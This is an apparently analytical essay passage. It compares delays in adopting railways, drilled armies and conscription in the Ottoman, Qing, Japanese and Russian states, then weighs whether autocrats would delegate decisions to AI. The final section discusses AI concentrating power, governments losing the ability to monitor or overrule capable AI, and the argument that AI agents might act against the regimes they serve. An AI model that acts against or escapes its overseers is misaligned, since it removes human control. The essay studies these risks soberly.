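| Use on a scale that matters | 1875, trains reach Sevastopol | 1877, mobilization against the Ottomans |
| Waiting time | 26 years | 43 years |
| Decision delay | 1 year | 18 years |
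| Building time | 18 years | 3 years |

If the 1842 order counts as Russia's lasting decision on railways, the decision came 14 years before the defeat of 1856, and there is no delay between defeat and decision to measure. Russia would then be a case in which the ruler adopted a technology without first losing a war, but built too little of it to help in the next one.

The army's building time of three years is too short, because Milyutin had been reorganizing the army since 1862. Dating the decision to 1862 would cut the decision delay from 18 years to 6 and raise the building time to 15. But 1874 is the better date for a conscript army, because nobles were exempt until then and might have remained so. Ending serfdom took five of the 18 years, and the 1874 conscription law would have been hard to imagine without that reform.

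## How long the delays lasted and what set their length

Russia approved a national railway programme within a year of its defeat in Crimea but took 18 years to pass a general conscription law. Delays varied just as much within the other regimes, so the table has a row for each technology rather than for each state. The last three columns are in years.

| Regime and technology | Proven use abroad | Shock | Lasting decision | Use at scale | Waiting time | Decision delay | Building time |
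|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman: drilled infantry | 1697 | 1774 | 1826 | 1844 | 77 | 52 | 18 |
| Qing: modern weapons | 1840 | 1860 | 1861 | 1867 | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Qing: railways | 1830 | 1860 | 1889 | 1906 | 30 | 29 | 17 |
| Qing: Western-style army | 1840 | 1860 | 1901 | 1911 | 20 | 41 | 10 |
| Japan: modern guns and ships | 1840 | 1853 | 1853 | 1868 | 13 | Under 1 | 15 |
| Japan: conscript army | 1793 | 1853 | 1873 | 1877 | 60 | 20 | 4 |
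| Russia: railway network | 1830 | 1856 | 1857 | 1875 | 26 | 1 | 18 |
| Russia: short-service army | 1813 | 1856 | 1874 | 1877 | 43 | 18 | 3 |

For the Qing army, the decision date is the 1901 reorganization. By 1911 the new units were strong enough to matter, but they turned against the court. Their mutiny at Wuchang led one province after another to declare independence. Ottoman printing has no row because no military shock clearly led to the 1727 licence.

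These rules set the dates used to measure the three delays. Proven use abroad counts only if the regime could have learned of it. The shock is the foreign defeat or threat after which officials kept trying to reform. Use at scale begins when the technology plays a large part in a war or the government uses it regularly.

The rule for what counts as a shock makes the decision delays look shorter than they would if every defeat counted. If rulers ignored a defeat, the years after it count as waiting time rather than as part of the decision delay.

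Long delays partly reflect a lack of dangerous enemies. Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) explains Europe's lead in gunpowder weapons with a model of repeated military contests in which rulers learn by doing. Hoffman adds that the lead also depended on political incentives and military conditions, so competition alone cannot explain it.

### How the choice of shock changes the result

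Historians of China disagree about which defeat to count from. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, start with the First Opium War, which ended in 1842. Haym and Motin expect adaptation only after 1860. Ma and Rubin (2024), in *Ideology and economic change*, emphasize Japan's naval victory of 1894–95, which they argue nobody could justify within the prevailing imperial ideology. These starting points span more than fifty years, so the length of the decision delay depends heavily on which one is used.

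| Qing decision | Counting from 1842 | Counting from 1860 | Counting from 1895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arsenal, 1861 | 19 years | 1 year | Decided 34 years before |
| Railways, 1889 | 47 years | 29 years | Decided 6 years before |
| Army reorganization, 1901 | 59 years | 41 years | 6 years |

China's army reform looks faster than Japan's, which took 20 years, if the delay is counted from 1895. Ma and Rubin plausibly explain why Chinese opinion changed when it did, but defining the shock as the defeat that changed people's minds will nearly always make the delay short. A better starting point for comparing regimes is 1860, when foreign troops first entered the capital.

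For the Ottomans, one could start from the janissary revolt of 1807 instead of the defeat of 1774. This would cut the decision delay from 52 years to 19 and raise the waiting time from 77 years to 110. However, the revolt was a domestic event, and it showed the sultans the strength of the opposition rather than of foreign armies. Haym and Motin start later still, from the war with Russia of 1828–29, and count the reforms of 1839 as the response. That gives a delay of ten years, but it leaves out Mahmud II's destruction of the janissaries, which came before the war.

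### Whether the change was rapid

Neorealists, as Haym and Motin summarize them, expect a state to "rapidly imitate" a rival's better way of generating power. The time from the shock to use at scale tests this well because it does not depend on the disputed decision dates. Weapons took 7 years in China and 15 in Japan. Railways took 19 years in Russia and 46 in China. Armies took 21 years in Russia, 24 in Japan, 51 in China and 70 in the Ottoman Empire.

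Tax and school reforms were slow too. Japan announced eight years of compulsory schooling in 1872 and a national land tax in 1873, about two decades after Perry arrived. It founded a central bank in 1882. China abolished its civil service examinations 45 years after the occupation of Beijing, and its reform of provincial finance was still incomplete when the dynasty fell.

States therefore decided rapidly to buy or make weapons, but they took at least two decades to change their armies. Japan has a reputation for speed largely because people count from 1868, when the Meiji government took power. That government introduced conscription within five years, but 15 years of the delay had already passed under the shogunate.

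### What shortened or lengthened the decision delay

Armed insiders caused much of the longest delay, the Ottoman one. Selim III decided on drilled infantry 18 years after the defeat of 1774, and the janissaries delayed it another 34 years by overthrowing him. Russian nobles disliked conscription but had no army of their own to stop it. New guns usually didn't threaten armed insiders, which helps explain why rulers decided to acquire them so quickly. But the Chinese court took 29 years to accept railways, even though no one with his own army was blocking them.

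Low tax revenue was part of the problem in China. The Qing state collected about 30 million taels of silver a year in 1800 and, by Haym and Motin's account, barely more in 1890. The court feared that a higher land tax would cause revolts and that local officials would pocket much of it. Sng and Moriguchi (2014) argue in *Asia's little divergence* that the larger a ruler's territory, the less closely he can watch his officials, so he keeps taxes low to stop them from extorting too much from taxpayers. Debin Ma, an economic historian interviewed for On Humans' *The Eastern Path to Modernity*, calculates that a Chinese peasant could pay a year's taxes with about two days' work, compared with 17 to 20 days in Britain.

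Some of the money existed, but Beijing did not control it. The Qing state's reported income rose from 105 million taels in 1903 to 235 million in 1908, according to figures cited by Koyama et al., as provinces preparing for fiscal reform declared revenue they had hidden. States could also borrow. Russia's railway programme of 1857 relied on foreign investors, and Japan sold its first bonds in London in 1870. The Qing court mostly avoided foreign loans for railways until after 1895.

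Rivalry inside the state helped shorten delays where the rivals could keep what they built. Japan's domains owned their guns and could use them against the shogun, so each had a strong reason to keep up. China's governors also founded arsenals quickly, but they depended on the court for their posts, and the court did not want them to become too strong. Koyama and colleagues describe how the court quietly encouraged scholars to criticize powerful governors. In 1870 it sent one governor, Zeng Guofan, to investigate a massacre of Christians in Tianjin, then failed to defend him when conservatives called him a traitor. His treatment probably made other officials more reluctant to sponsor projects such as railways.

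A shock also had to make the gap obvious. Russia's muskets were outranged in Crimea, which was hard to explain away. But after 1860, Chinese conservatives could still say that Beijing had held back, and neighbouring states kept sending tribute, which suggested that China's standing was intact.

However, an obvious gap with foreign powers does not always help reformers. According to a theory that the economist Murat Iyigun helped develop, people are unsure how a new technology will fit with their institutions and beliefs, and in times of rapid change this uncertainty can make them value tradition more. In China, conservatives staged a coup against the Hundred Days' reforms in 1898, only three years after the clearest defeat of all, the one by Japan.

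Foreign sellers shortened the delay in acquiring weapons much more than the delay in building armies. Satsuma and Li Hongzhang could buy rifles and warships, but Mahmud II struggled to get good officers and could not buy a tax system abroad.

These eight rows are too few to measure the separate effects of five conditions, especially because several often occurred together. The evidence is strongest for armed insiders, because one Ottoman sultan's reforms failed while the janissaries had allies, and a later sultan's succeeded once the janissaries had lost those allies.

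### Why Japan changed faster than China

Haym and Motin trace the difference between China and Japan to China's long dominance and Japan's long weakness. They reject geography as an explanation because it seems to predict the opposite. Japan was protected by the sea, while China had long borders with expanding empires and should have been more anxious to reform.

Koyama and colleagues argue that threats on several borders can weaken a large state's government instead of pushing it to modernize. In 1858, while fighting Britain and France, China ceded 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid a second war. In 1874 senior officials were still arguing whether to defend the coast or the inland frontier first.

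Their model represents a country as a line of length χ with an enemy at each end. An enemy's power to do damage, Λ at the frontier, falls by α for each unit of distance inland. A government's strength, M at its base, falls by β for each unit of distance from there. If the enemy overruns a strip wider than δ, the subjects revolt. When the two threats are equal, a single government based in the middle needs

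M = Λ − αδ + β(χ/2 − δ)

If two governments share the country, each can put its base near its own frontier and needs a strength of only Λ − αδ. Strength M costs each government 10 + 0.1M², and each unit of territory yields 10 in tax. Koyama and colleagues set α = 4, β = 8 and δ = 0.4, with a length of 2 for Japan and 18 for China. Suppose Japan faces a threat of 5 from each side and China a threat of 20.

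| | Surplus with one government | Combined surplus with two governments |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3.3 | −2.3 |
| China | −590 | 92 |

Two Japanese governments would each pay the fixed cost of 10 and go bankrupt, so Japan does better to unite. China does better to divide, because a single government would go bankrupt when its strength has to reach 8.6 units from the middle to each threatened strip.

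In the model, reform requires some government strength everywhere, to overcome those who would lose from it. A united Japan already has this. In a divided China, each government's strength extends only 2.3 units from its base, so most of the interior is out of reach. Reform there costs extra, and leaders will disagree about whether the gains are worth it.

Nobody has measured these values, and β is fixed in the model, although railways and telegraphs would have reduced it. If β were about 2.65 instead of 8, a single Chinese government could barely cover its costs. The court therefore had another reason to want railways, which would have helped hold the empire together. This makes its long resistance to them harder to explain by size alone.

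Koyama and colleagues also deny that the Japanese public was more open to change. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the land tax, the new schools and conscription, and in some prefectures rumours spread that the government was draining people's blood and sending it along the telegraph wires to foreigners. The government executed ringleaders but also made concessions, cutting the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value in 1877 and compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880. This is good evidence that Japan's government was better able to overcome resistance, though it does not refute Haym and Motin, whose theory is about leaders and elites.

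Ma and Rubin agree with Haym and Motin that ideas mattered but trace them to political structure. They contrast Japan's decentralized feudal regime with China's centralized bureaucracy. Ma (2021), in *Ideology and the Contours of Economic Changes in Modern China during 1850-1950*, argues that the Qing court monopolized power and ideology, so change usually had to start from outside the empire. He finds that few Chinese founded modern firms until the 1890s, although Western firms had been opening in the treaty ports since the 1840s. The timing fits his argument, but the court's restrictions on private industry would have had the same effect. Ma, Rubin and Yin (2026), in *On the Origins of Modern East Asia*, shift the emphasis to political centralization and the kinds of knowledge each country acquired. They distinguish knowledge of how things work (propositional) from knowledge of how to do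 things (prescriptive).

The sources disagree most sharply about Japan's decentralization. In the On Humans interview, Ma says that decentralization let local leaders try out Western techniques before the Meiji state applied them nationally. Haym and Motin say that it slowed military reform in the shogunate's last years. Both can be right about different stages. Saga built its furnace three years before Perry arrived, but Japan introduced national conscription only after abolishing the domains. China after 1860 is also an awkward example of centralization, because its governors by then controlled much of the money and many of the troops.

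Russia's case weakens both size and past dominance as explanations for long delays. Russia was huge, had to guard several frontiers during the Crimean War, and had been a leading military power for more than a century, yet it adopted general conscription two years sooner after its shock than Japan did after its own. Koyama and colleagues count Russia's collapse in 1917 as support for their theory, but the collapse came six decades after the Crimean War and during a world war. Their account is most convincing on why Beijing lacked money and local control. Haym and Motin better explain why, before 1895, so many officials denied that China needed more than new weapons.

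### States that were conquered or changed little

All four regimes in the table survived their shocks. Leaving out the states that did not survive makes the delays look shorter, because a state that needed sixty years to reform but lost its independence after thirty would not appear in the table. Koyama and colleagues note that Korea, Vietnam and Sulu (a sultanate in what is now the Philippines) lost their independence despite long histories as states. In their model, a very small country collapses under even a modest threat, however it organizes itself.

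Korea's first clashes with Western forces made it less willing to change. French troops in 1866 and American troops in 1871 attacked its coastal forts and then left, and the court treated both withdrawals as victories. After Japan imposed a trade treaty in 1876, the king formed a small modern unit under a Japanese instructor. In 1882 soldiers of the old army, whose pay was months overdue, mutinied and killed the instructor. Most of the Korean thinkers who later led calls for reform had trained in Japan, according to the encyclopedia article *Modernity*. Japan annexed the country in 1910.

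Burma reformed after Britain took its coast in two wars. King Mindon, who came to the throne in 1853, bought steamers, built factories and introduced a household tax. But he had to import weapons and machinery through ports that Britain now controlled, and Britain conquered the rest of the country in 1885.

Siam (now Thailand) began to reform without first losing a war to a Western power. It accepted a British trade treaty in 1855. King Chulalongkorn's early reforms led to an armed standoff with a rival prince in 1874–75, and he then moved slowly until many of the older officials had died or retired. He created Western-style ministries in 1892, the year before French gunboats forced their way to Bangkok, and introduced conscription in 1905. Siam lost territory but stayed independent, partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies.

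Ethiopia held off an invader mainly by buying weapons. A British expedition defeated Emperor Tewodros II in 1868 and then withdrew. Menelik II later acquired many modern rifles, some of them from Italy, and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Regional lords still raised most of his troops, so he won without the kind of army reform that took Japan and Russia two decades. Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936.

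Persia is the strongest counterexample to the claim that defeat forces adoption. It lost territory to Russia in wars that ended in 1813 and 1828. Crown Prince Abbas Mirza had begun drilling European-style troops during the first war, but the force decayed after he died in 1833. A reforming chief minister, Amir Kabir, founded a modern college, but the shah dismissed him in 1851 and had him killed. Persia adopted general conscription only in 1925, under Reza Khan, who became shah that year. Counting from 1813, the decision delay was 112 years. The blogger Pseudoerasmus (2014) lists Reza Khan among the region's "self-conscious modernisers" in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*. Persia survived largely because Britain and Russia each kept the other from taking all of it. Foreign pressure could even prevent adoption, as in 1890, when Russia made the shah promise to allow no railways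 for ten years.

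## What rulers kept and what they lost by modernizing

Persia's Qajar dynasty kept its throne until 1925, although its army could not have withstood Russia's. Japan's shogunate began rearming in 1853 and lost power 15 years later. Modernizing could evidently save a country while the rulers who ordered it lost power, so it helps to distinguish between the state, the regime and the ruler's personal authority.

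A state survives if no foreign power annexes it or breaks it up. A regime survives if the same dynasty or ruling group still controls the government. A ruler's personal authority survives if he can overrule his ministers and generals on the matters he cares about most.

| | State | Regime | Ruler's personal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | Lost nearly all its European land by 1913 and broke up after the First World War | The palace lost control in 1908–09, but the dynasty reigned until 1922 | Grew under Mahmud II and Abdulhamid II, then passed to officers |
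| China | Stayed independent but lost territory and had to accept foreign enclaves | The Qing abdicated in 1912 | Passed partly to governors, then to the general Yuan Shikai |
| Japan | Stayed independent | The shogunate fell in 1867–68 | The shogun lost his, and the emperor reigned but seldom ruled |
| Russia | Remained a great power until 1917 | The Romanovs fell in 1917 | Almost intact until 1905, then limited by a parliament |

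Counting from the shocks used earlier, the regime lasted another 15 years in Japan, 52 in China, 61 in Russia and 134 in the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman regime changed rulers several times in that period. The rebels of 1807 deposed Selim III but put his cousin on the throne, so the regime survived. Counting every ousted leader as a fallen regime likewise makes modern autocracies look about half as stable as they are.

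### Adopting the tool and keeping command

Abdulhamid II, who became sultan in 1876, went furthest in using new technology to rule in person. He suspended the Ottoman Empire's first constitution in 1878 and governed from his palace. By telegraph he could question a provincial governor and get an answer the same day without going through his ministers. As more of his subjects learned to read and communicate, he built a network of spies and informers to watch them. His censors also controlled the press. *Political Order in Changing Societies* (Huntington, 1968), a book on why reforming governments become unstable, discusses him.

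Rulers also kept control by owning the railways. From 1900 the Ottoman government built a line from Damascus towards Mecca. Donations from Muslims largely paid for it, so no foreign company had a claim on it. Russia had bought out many of its private lines by then, and Japan nationalized its main private companies in 1906–07. State ownership kept foreigners and rich subjects from controlling the railways, but the state still needed workers to run them.

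Rulers who granted constitutions tried to keep control of their armed forces. Japan's constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. The Qing constitutional outline of 1908 copied this and barred parliament from interfering. Russia's laws of 1906 also left the tsar in command of the armed forces.

Of these methods, choosing officers for their loyalty weakened the armed forces most. Abdulhamid distrusted academy graduates and favoured officers who had risen from the ranks. He let his fleet decay at anchor, probably because naval officers had helped to depose his uncle. China's regent dismissed Yuan Shikai in 1909, though Yuan had built the New Army's best units, and put his own brothers in charge of the navy and the general staff.

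Huntington describes the same habits in the monarchies of the 1960s. Kings moved officials around quickly, appointed enemies to competing posts and created rival forces so that the army could not unite against them, all of which made their governments less effective. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used new data on relations between governments and armies in wartime and found that regimes that took such precautions against coups appeared substantially less likely to win. The association does not show how much of the difference the precautions caused, since a regime that fears its officers may have other weaknesses. Abdulhamid's army did beat Greece in 1897, but Greece was a much weaker opponent than Russia.

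Autocrats need competent supporters, but competent supporters can become rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe this underlying problem in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022). In their theory, a leader who fears a popular revolt shares power more widely, while one who fears a coup purges his supporters and relies on a smaller group. If both dangers are high, he has to guess which is worse. Their statistical tests support the theory. The estimated risk of a revolt or coup predicted changes in institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did.

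After promising a constitution, the Qing court let the provinces elect assemblies in 1909. In May 1911 it appointed a cabinet in which Han Chinese, the great majority of the population, held only four of thirteen posts. This gave provincial elites a reason to organize, and they could do so in the assemblies.

### Officers who acted on their own

Rulers who modernized their armies also lost control of some decisions. Mobilizing a million men meant deciding years ahead which trains would carry each unit and where the men would eat. General staffs drew up these plans, and a monarch could reject a plan but could not write a replacement himself.

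In July 1914, Nicholas II had the legal right to decide how Russia mobilized, but his staff had prepared only one option that they considered workable. He approved general mobilization against Germany and Austria-Hungary, then cancelled it the same evening in the hope of avoiding war with Germany, and allowed mobilization only against Austria-Hungary. His generals told him that a partial mobilization would wreck the plan for a full one, and he gave in the next day.

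Trained officers could also turn against the ruler. In the Ottoman Empire, many of those stationed in Macedonia joined a secret society, the Committee of Union and Progress. They resented late pay and the promotion of favourites, and they feared that the European powers were about to take Macedonia from the empire. In July 1908 some of them led their men into the hills and demanded that Sultan Abdulhamid restore the constitution. He sent a trusted general to crush them, but an officer shot the general, and troops brought from Anatolia would not fight the rebels. After receiving telegrams from Macedonia that threatened a march on Istanbul, the sultan restored the constitution.

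The following April, soldiers and religious students in Istanbul rose against the new government. The army in Macedonia sent troops to the capital by rail, put down the uprising and had Abdulhamid deposed. The telegraph and the railway had strengthened him only while the people who ran them and the soldiers who travelled by rail obeyed him.

China's New Army played a similar role in 1911. Perhaps a third of the soldiers in Hubei province had joined revolutionary groups before the mutiny at Wuchang in October. The court recalled Yuan Shikai because his old subordinates would fight properly only for him. They retook two of the three rebel-held cities on the Yangtze, and Yuan then used the victory to bargain with both the court and the rebels. In January 1912 dozens of his commanders telegraphed the court in favour of a republic. The emperor abdicated within weeks, and Yuan became president.

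In Japan, officers took over much of policy without removing the monarch. The government set up a general staff in 1878 that reported directly to the emperor, partly to keep party politicians away from the army. From 1900, only serving generals and admirals could head the army and navy ministries. The army could therefore bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister and refusing to name another. It did this in 1912, when the cabinet would not pay for two new divisions. The government relaxed the rule in 1913 but restored it in 1936.

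This arrangement worked tolerably well while the men who designed it were alive, because several of them were generals and could settle disputes in private. Yamagata Aritomo, the most powerful of these generals, died in 1922. In September 1931 officers of the Japanese garrison in Manchuria blew up a short section of a Japanese-owned railway, blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as an excuse to conquer the region. The cabinet wanted to contain the fighting but failed, and resigned in December.

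Emperor Hirohito still had some authority when he chose to use it. In February 1936 about 1,400 soldiers occupied the centre of Tokyo and murdered several leading officials. Senior generals hesitated, but Hirohito insisted that the army suppress the mutiny, and it was over in four days. He did not use that authority in the same way to stop the war in China. Officers had gained their independence partly through formal rules and partly because no one above them was willing to enforce an order.

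The janissaries had deposed sultans for two centuries without any modern training, so modernization did not create the basic danger. But it left rulers unable to do without the people who threatened them. Mahmud II could destroy the janissaries because, at least in the long run, the army fought at least as well without them, whereas Abdulhamid could not destroy his academy graduates without losing the skills he had trained them in. The officers of 1908 also wanted to change how the empire was governed, while the janissaries had usually been satisfied with a new sultan and their old privileges.

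### Railways as a grievance and as a weapon

A largely unbuilt railway in Sichuan, a province in western China, helped to start a revolution. The provincial railway company had raised much of its money through a levy on land rents, so many landholders owned shares whether they wanted them or not. In May 1911 the court nationalized the trunk lines and borrowed from British, French, German and American banks to build them. It refused to compensate the Sichuan shareholders for money that a company manager had lost in speculation.

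Shareholders formed a league to protect the railway, and by late August shopkeepers and students in Chengdu, the provincial capital, were on strike. In September the governor arrested the leaders, and his troops killed dozens of people in a crowd demanding their release. The court sent soldiers from Hubei to restore order, which left fewer loyal troops at Wuchang when the garrison mutinied. The revolutionaries had already recruited so many soldiers that a mutiny was likely sooner or later. The railway dispute helps explain why it came that autumn and why so many wealthy people in the provinces abandoned the dynasty.

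The dispute was about money and provincial rights rather than trains, but in Russia railway workers put pressure on the government by stopping the trains themselves. On 20 October 1905 workers on the line from Moscow to Kazan went on strike, and within about a week the strikers had stopped nearly the whole network. Factory workers, telegraph operators and even some civil servants joined them. The government could not easily move troops or food. On 30 October Nicholas II promised civil liberties and an elected parliament.

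Kankrin, Nicholas I's finance minister, was therefore partly right to associate railways with unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson go further, describing the 1905 revolution as the culmination of unrest that industrialization had brought since the Crimean War. Industry did bring together the workers who led the strikes. But Russia had also just lost a war to Japan, troops had shot peaceful demonstrators in St Petersburg that January, and the peasants who burned manor houses wanted land. Industrialization better explains how the strikers could paralyse the government than why so many Russians were angry at once.

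The government recovered partly because it kept one railway line running, the one from St Petersburg to Moscow that Nicholas I had ordered in 1842. When an armed uprising began in Moscow in December, strikers failed to close the line, and a guards regiment arrived on it and crushed the revolt. In 1907 the tsar dissolved parliament and changed the election law to favour landowners. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory well, since he shared power when a mass revolt threatened him and took some of it back once the danger had passed.

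By 1917 he had lost control of the same tools. When protests and mutinies broke out in Petrograd (the wartime name of St Petersburg) that March, Nicholas tried to return there by train from army headquarters, but turned back because he heard that rebels held the railway line ahead. His chief of staff telegraphed the front commanders to ask whether Nicholas should abdicate. They advised him to, and he signed the same day.

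### The king's dilemma

Huntington called the general problem the king's dilemma, a choice between success and survival. A king has to concentrate power in his own hands to push reforms past nobles, clergy and local notables. The reforms produce new groups, such as educated officials, officers and workers, who expect a share in politics. But the king has built a system in which all authority comes from him, so he cannot easily give them one. Both the old elites whose power he took and the new groups he shuts out resent him.

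A reforming king could become a figurehead, share power with a parliament or go on ruling alone. Huntington thought few would choose to become figureheads, because a man who has fought for years to impose his will is likely to think himself indispensable. Sharing power creates a dispute over whether ministers answer to the king or to parliament, although imperial Germany lived with that dispute for almost half a century. A king who rules alone can hire ambitious people one at a time, slow down his reforms or rely on repression. Alexander II freed the serfs but refused to share power with an elected assembly, and revolutionaries assassinated him in 1881.

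Repression makes a king depend on his soldiers. After the army saved Ethiopia's emperor from a coup by his bodyguard in 1960, he had little choice but to raise the army's pay. In 1962 the shah of Iran lost a reforming prime minister, apparently because the minister wanted to pay for land reform by cutting the army from 200,000 men to 150,000. The shah could not risk offending his officers just after offending the landlords.

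Huntington called the future of such monarchies "bleak", and later events allow a rough test. Of the ten countries he used to introduce the dilemma, five overthrew their monarchs within eleven years of his book (Libya, Cambodia, Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Iran), and Nepal abolished its monarchy in 2008. Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Thailand still have kings or emirs, and Cambodia restored its monarchy in 1993, though the king has little power. That is a good record for a political prediction, but a comparison group would make it more convincing, because many republics in Asia and Africa also had coups in those years.

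The monarchies that survived show the limits of Huntington's dilemma. Just after protesters drove out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, Lucas (2011) reported that a number of analysts expected Arab monarchies to outlast the republics. Oil partly explains why the Saudi and Kuwaiti monarchies survived, and Huntington had predicted that rich oil states could absorb more of their educated subjects into government jobs. Bhutan is a clearer exception. Huntington had found no case of a peaceful, direct move from absolute monarchy to a government responsible to parliament, but Bhutan's kings arranged one, with elections in 2008.

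Among the older cases, Japan escaped the dilemma for longest. The Meiji leaders centralized power, abolished their own class's privileges and still dominated the government for decades. Huntington argues that the emperor gave legitimacy to whoever governed but almost never ruled, so a change of government did not threaten the throne. The Meiji Emperor was only fifteen when the new leaders "restored" him to power, which made it easier for them to govern in his name. Huntington's explanation is persuasive, but it does not show how a sultan or tsar who wanted to rule in person could have solved the problem. The Ottoman officers of 1908 forced a similar arrangement on the sultan, leaving him on his throne while they governed.

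Russia is harder to explain with this dilemma. If reform after 1856 brought down the tsars, it took 61 years, and a theory that allows such a long delay could explain the fall of almost any government. The dilemma helps predict who is likely to remove a reformer but is little help in predicting when.

### Whether defeat or reform removed them

Defeat could also remove rulers even without reform. In *War and the Fate of Regimes*, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) examined every country that took part in an international war between 1816 and 1975. They found that violent regime change started by people inside the country was related to the war's result, its costs, and whether the country had started the war or been the target. These relationships held up when they checked them against other explanations. They concluded that domestic politics affects national security policy more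 than realists and neorealists generally believe.

In the four histories, the rulers in power when the shocks came all soon died of natural causes. Sultan Mustafa III died six months before the peace of 1774, the shogun Ieyoshi within weeks of Perry's arrival, Nicholas I a year before the Crimean War ended, and the Xianfeng emperor the year after foreign troops entered Beijing. None of them was overthrown for losing, but four rulers are too few to count against a study of 160 years of wars. Later defeats did more damage. Defeat by Japan helped set off the Russian revolution of 1905, and the First World War destroyed both the Romanov and Ottoman dynasties.

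Refusing to reform was dangerous too, so the fall of a reformer does not show that he chose badly. Suppose a king who refuses reform runs a 4 percent risk each year of losing his throne to an invader and a 1 percent risk of losing it to a revolt. Reform cuts the risk from invasion to 1 percent but raises the risk from revolt to 3 percent. His chance of still being in power after 20 years is 36 percent if he refuses and 44 percent if he reforms. Reform is the better choice, but more than half of the kings who reform would still fall in that time, three-quarters of them to their own subjects. A historian who studied only the fallen reformers would conclude that reform had ruined them.

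The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real risks for the Qing or the Romanovs. Burma and Korea, which lost their independence, suggest that the risk from abroad was large for weaker states. The First World War makes the Russian and Ottoman cases even harder to interpret, because it also brought down the monarchies of Germany and Austria-Hungary. Germany had industrialized far more thoroughly than Russia, and its emperor lost his throne only twenty months after the tsar. Too little modernization explains the tsar's fall at least as well as too much, since Russia's army ran short of rifles and shells in 1915 and by early 1917 its railways could not keep Petrograd supplied with bread.

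## How far the comparison with AI holds

The tsar fell in 1917 partly because Russia had modernized too little to fight Germany. A similar danger underlies the argument that an autocrat who refuses to delegate decisions to AI will fall behind states that do. The argument has five premises:

1. A state that lets AI systems make military or economic decisions becomes stronger than one in which people make those decisions with AI's help.
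2. At least one rival state delegates decisions in this way.
3. The gap in strength grows until it endangers states that have not delegated.
4. The ruler of an insulated regime notices the danger in time, or suffers a defeat that his regime survives.
5. He responds by delegating decisions to AI himself.

The historical cases support the fourth premise most strongly. All four regimes eventually responded to a defeat or threat, although Persia lost a war in 1813 and did not adopt general conscription until 1925. The cases also show that a technological gap can become dangerous, as Russia's did in Crimea. They provide no evidence on whether AI will make better decisions than generals and ministers, or whether any government will trust it to. On the last premise, threatened rulers did adopt foreign technology, but none handed decisions to a machine.

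### The case from competition between states

Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to lose ground to countries that give more power to AI. They think moving early is especially advantageous in weapons, economic planning and diplomacy. AI systems could also analyse data around the clock and put new regulations into force almost at once. For example, if one army's AI can redirect supplies within a minute of an attack, but the enemy's generals need two hours to approve each change, the slower army might lose the battle while its generals are still deciding.

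An autocrat has an extra reason to want AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their owner can control them, do not take bribes, build a following or defy orders out of conviction. Janissaries and academy-trained officers brought down sultans because they could organize and disobey.

A ruler might also delegate work to AI in small steps that he later cannot reverse. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that lost expertise and sunk costs would also make it hard for public administrations to take work back from AI. It describes a "competence-control dilemma", in which governments want capable agents but struggle to monitor or overrule agents far more capable than themselves.

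A general staff that let AI plan its mobilization could, after ten years, have no officers left who can write such a plan. The ruler could then reject the AI's plan but would have nothing to put in its place. Nicholas II was in much the same position with his human staff in July 1914.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. Refusing a superior system might look irresponsible, and once AI took over, operations would become too complex for people to oversee. "Inevitably" is too strong. The janissaries resisted drill for decades after drilled armies had beaten them, because it threatened their income. Officers whose jobs AI would take may resist it for the same reason, though their resistance might only delay the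 change.

### The case that a few people keep control

Many people who worry about AI and political power expect AI to concentrate power in the hands of a few people. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, explained this view in an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Today, anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many people to cooperate. Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit. A small group could run as many copies of an AI worker as its computers allowed, all serving the group's interests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme outcome in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all global power.

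Obedient machines would solve the problem that defeated Abdulhamid II in 1908, when the troops he brought from Anatolia refused to fight the rebels. A ruler with such machines would need fewer soldiers and officials, and those who remained would have less bargaining power. Most people would lose their influence over the state, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the ruler would gain that influence.

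AI could give a ruler new allies even before it can replace soldiers. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) suggests that China's AI sector may produce elites who owe their success to Xi Jinping, which would give him more freedom in dealing with established elites. Kaire adds that the extent of this effect is not yet known. Mahmud II used his gunners against the janissaries in a similar way.

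Supporters of the competition argument can answer with an example of two rival states. State A orders its AI to make the state as strong as possible. State B gives the same order but adds that its ruler must stay in charge. B's AI has to satisfy an extra condition, so A should win, and no human controls A any longer.

The answer works only if the extra condition is a significant burden. If AI reliably follows instructions, the burden is small, because B's ruler can let it run the economy and even the war while he keeps the right to set its aims. If AI is unreliable, B has to spend time on safeguards. Suppose that, without safeguards, A is equally likely to be ready at any time from three months before B to three months after, and that whoever is ready first wins everything. B then wins half the time if safeguards cause no delay, a third of the time if they take one month, and never if they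 take three. In real contests, the first to be ready seldom wins everything, and a state that is a few weeks behind usually survives.

Both sides' arguments therefore depend on how easily a ruler can make AI obey. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that rulers cannot make it obey, and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Regimes control people by punishing disobedience and encouraging loyalty, but an AI agent does not fear prison and has no real attachment to a party or nation. It might act against the regime at the same time as citizens who had lost their jobs to AI were becoming resentful.

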